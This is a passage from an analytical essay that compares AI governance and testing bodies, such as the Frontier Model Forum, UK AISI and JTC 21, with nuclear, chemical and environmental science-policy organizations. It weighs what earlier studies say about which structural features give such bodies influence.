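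Comparing the Forum before and after its 2025 information-sharing agreement is more useful. Before the agreement, it tried briefings on material that members were publishing anyway. Afterward, it reported exchanges of vulnerabilities and jailbreaks. Its funding and scope stayed much the same, so the agreement probably helped. But this is evidence only about sharing, since the Forum hasn't described any decision that changed as a result.

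JTC 21 and SC 42 are a closer match because both worked on the same text, ISO/IEC 42001. The biggest difference was that the European Commission could reject the text for the AI Act, and judged it unsuitable, whereas nobody with that power oversees SC 42. EU grants to consumer groups and trade unions may also have had some effect.

This is good evidence that a backstop can change what a standard requires, but it doesn't yet show whether companies change what they do. SC 42 has had more effect on companies so far, because some have been certified to its standard, while the AI Act's rules on quality management don't apply yet.

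The best-measured comparison is Responsible Care before and after certification. The program and many of its members stayed the same, and economists could compare them with plants outside it. Certification gave the association more reliable information about its members but no new penalty, and neither emissions nor accidents changed measurably. Government rules were expanding over the same years, but they applied to non-members too. Access probably achieves little if the auditor doesn't measure the harm and a firm that does badly loses nothing.

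The UK AISI is a test case for the difference between having a right to access models and having permission. After the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from it, its staff, budget and scope stayed the same, but it could no longer count on early access. Nobody outside the labs and governments knows yet whether British testers missed any flaws as a result.

### What earlier reviews found

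Researchers have compared far more cases in environmental policy than in AI. *Science-Policy Relations*, Jensen-Ryan's 2017 doctoral thesis, compares 39 published cases of people trying to bring science into environmental decisions, selected from 6,057 titles. Jensen-Ryan recorded which of 47 features each case had, such as industry funding or a boundary organization, and which of eight outcomes it had, ranging from greater awareness among policymakers to new laws. Articles often left out details, so Jensen-Ryan interviewed one of the researchers behind each case to check these entries.

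These were some of the statistically significant results:

| Feature | Outcome | Share of cases without the feature | Share of cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boundary organization took part | The government created a committee on the issue | 0% | 52% |
| An affected industry provided funding | Policymakers became more aware of the science | 100% | 69% |
| The organizers made their process more transparent | The science shaped legislation | 37% | 83% |
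| The work took place at national level | The science shaped legislation | 29% | 68% |
| The work used both quantitative and qualitative evidence | The science shaped legislation | 81% | 30% |

Cases with a boundary organization were not significantly more likely to lead to new laws or to their implementation. Forming a committee is a weaker outcome, because a government can do so to avoid making a decision. Jensen-Ryan also suggests that officials may form committees because they don't trust the boundary organization. A legislative mandate was not associated with any outcome. This is some evidence against the importance of a legal backstop, but it is indirect, because a law can create a body without imposing consequences for ignoring it.

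Jensen-Ryan concluded that a formal organization may matter less than a process that makes research relevant, fair and credible. As a group, seven features meant to make research relevant, including adapting its scope to the decision and gathering local views, were associated with four of the eight outcomes.

The individual results are much less reliable than they look. Testing 47 features against eight outcomes took 376 tests, each with a 5% threshold. If no feature had any effect, about 19 tests would still pass by chance (376 × 0.05 = 18.8), or somewhat fewer because one of the methods is cautious with small samples. Only 21 passed, so chance could explain most of them, perhaps including the strange finding that using two kinds of evidence made legislation less likely. The grouped results were stronger than chance would predict, but 39 cases are few for fitting seven features at once.

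The features that showed no statistically significant link to influence could still matter. Even a difference between 33% of cases without a feature and 67% of cases with it was only borderline significant, so the study would have missed many effects of a useful size.

The people who checked the coding had studied the cases themselves and may have judged them generously. They included Guston, Cash and Clark, who developed much of the theory.

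In the thesis, Jensen-Ryan also examined three disputes over water policy in the US state of Georgia and found that informal relationships among a handful of groups explained more than the formal features did. The table of ten bodies leaves out such relationships, but they also mattered in the Sumatran coffee district, where the CGIAR program succeeded because people trusted a few individuals.

*Practice at the Boundaries* (Bednarek, Wyborn and colleagues, 2016) reports on a two-day workshop for 49 people who work between science, policy and society. One group there listed structural factors such as funding source, budget stability, age, oversight and independence from a parent organization, but struggled to see how these related to how organizations worked.

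The group was clearer about trade-offs. A unit inside an advocacy organization may know what policymakers need, but its parent's campaigning can make people doubt its research. A unit inside a university has many experts nearby, but universities often don't reward those experts for making their work useful.

Practitioners' experience gives some support to the idea that a body needs its own staff. *Boundary spanning at the science–policy interface* (Bednarek, Wyborn and colleagues, 2018) observes that linking research to decisions takes so much time that people usually do it full-time or as part of a team. The paper is about skilled go-betweens, though, whereas the influential AI bodies employ testers. Its 18 authors were also making the case for their own profession, and they didn't compare organizations with and without such staff.

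### Sharing secrets and letting outsiders check

The features also conflict with one another. A small, confidential group makes it easier for rivals to share information, while a large membership and published results make it easier for outsiders to check what the group does.

A lab with an embarrassing flaw to report would sensibly choose a smaller group, where a leak is less likely. If each member independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is 94% with six members, as in the Frontier Model Forum, and 37% with 98, the number of partners the Partnership on AI had in 2020. But outsiders would have no way to tell if six companies exchanged nothing important and called it a success.

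The Health Effects Institute and INPO partly avoided this problem by letting a few outsiders see what the public could not. The Institute gave this access to an independent research team, and INPO gave it to a regulator. The Forum has no such outsider.

Penalties create a similar conflict, because a member that expects punishment has a reason to hide its mistakes. INPO seems to manage this by going to the regulator very rarely, so members can admit ordinary problems without much fear but know that they could lose the plant for persistent neglect.

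Bednarek and colleagues recommend firewalls between parts of an organization. An AI body could have one team that receives confidential warnings and another that audits the first team's records and publishes totals. The auditors would need secure funding and some protection from dismissal, so that the members couldn't stop them from reporting anything awkward.

A narrow scope can help testers do better work on a few well-defined dangers, but someone has to choose those dangers, and the choice can discourage groups with other concerns from taking part. When the British and American institutes concentrated on security, groups concerned about bias lost most of their reason to participate.

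### Why the comparison could mislead

Ten bodies are too few to separate the effects of seven features. Technical staff, a fairly narrow scope and some access to non-public information often occur together, as at INPO, the Health Effects Institute, CAISI and the UK AISI. Influence may depend on the combination, since testers can't do much without access, and a lab has little reason to give access to people who can't use it.

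The definition of influence also favors bodies that do testing, because the security flaws they find leave a clear record, with a date, a description and a fix.

Even large effects can leave little evidence. Bednarek and colleagues describe a project in the Bahamas in which the American Museum of Natural History brought marine scientists together with officials and fishing communities. Fifteen years later, the government protected about five million hectares of sea. The only evidence linking the protection to the project is a thank-you note from an official, who said the museum's work had started it.

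Failures are even harder to find. *Building university-based boundary organisations that facilitate impacts on environmental policy and practice* (Cvitanovic, Löf and colleagues, 2018) notes that research organizations seldom evaluate such initiatives and rarely publish the results when they do. A body that closed after two years without achieving anything is unlikely to be the subject of a case study. If many failed bodies also had technical staff and a narrow scope, those features would look more useful than they are.

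Influence may also lead to these structural features, because governments tend to back bodies that already matter. NIST's risk management framework was well known before Texas gave companies a legal defense for following it, so its legal status is partly a result of its influence. Success can also lead to access. CAISI signed testing agreements with three more labs only after it had found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

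This is less of a problem for INPO and JTC 21. American nuclear operators already had a regulator when they founded INPO, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act before JTC 21 began work. But the danger that leads a government to regulate an industry can also make companies more willing to listen. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators might have taken one another's advice seriously even if the regulator had been weak.
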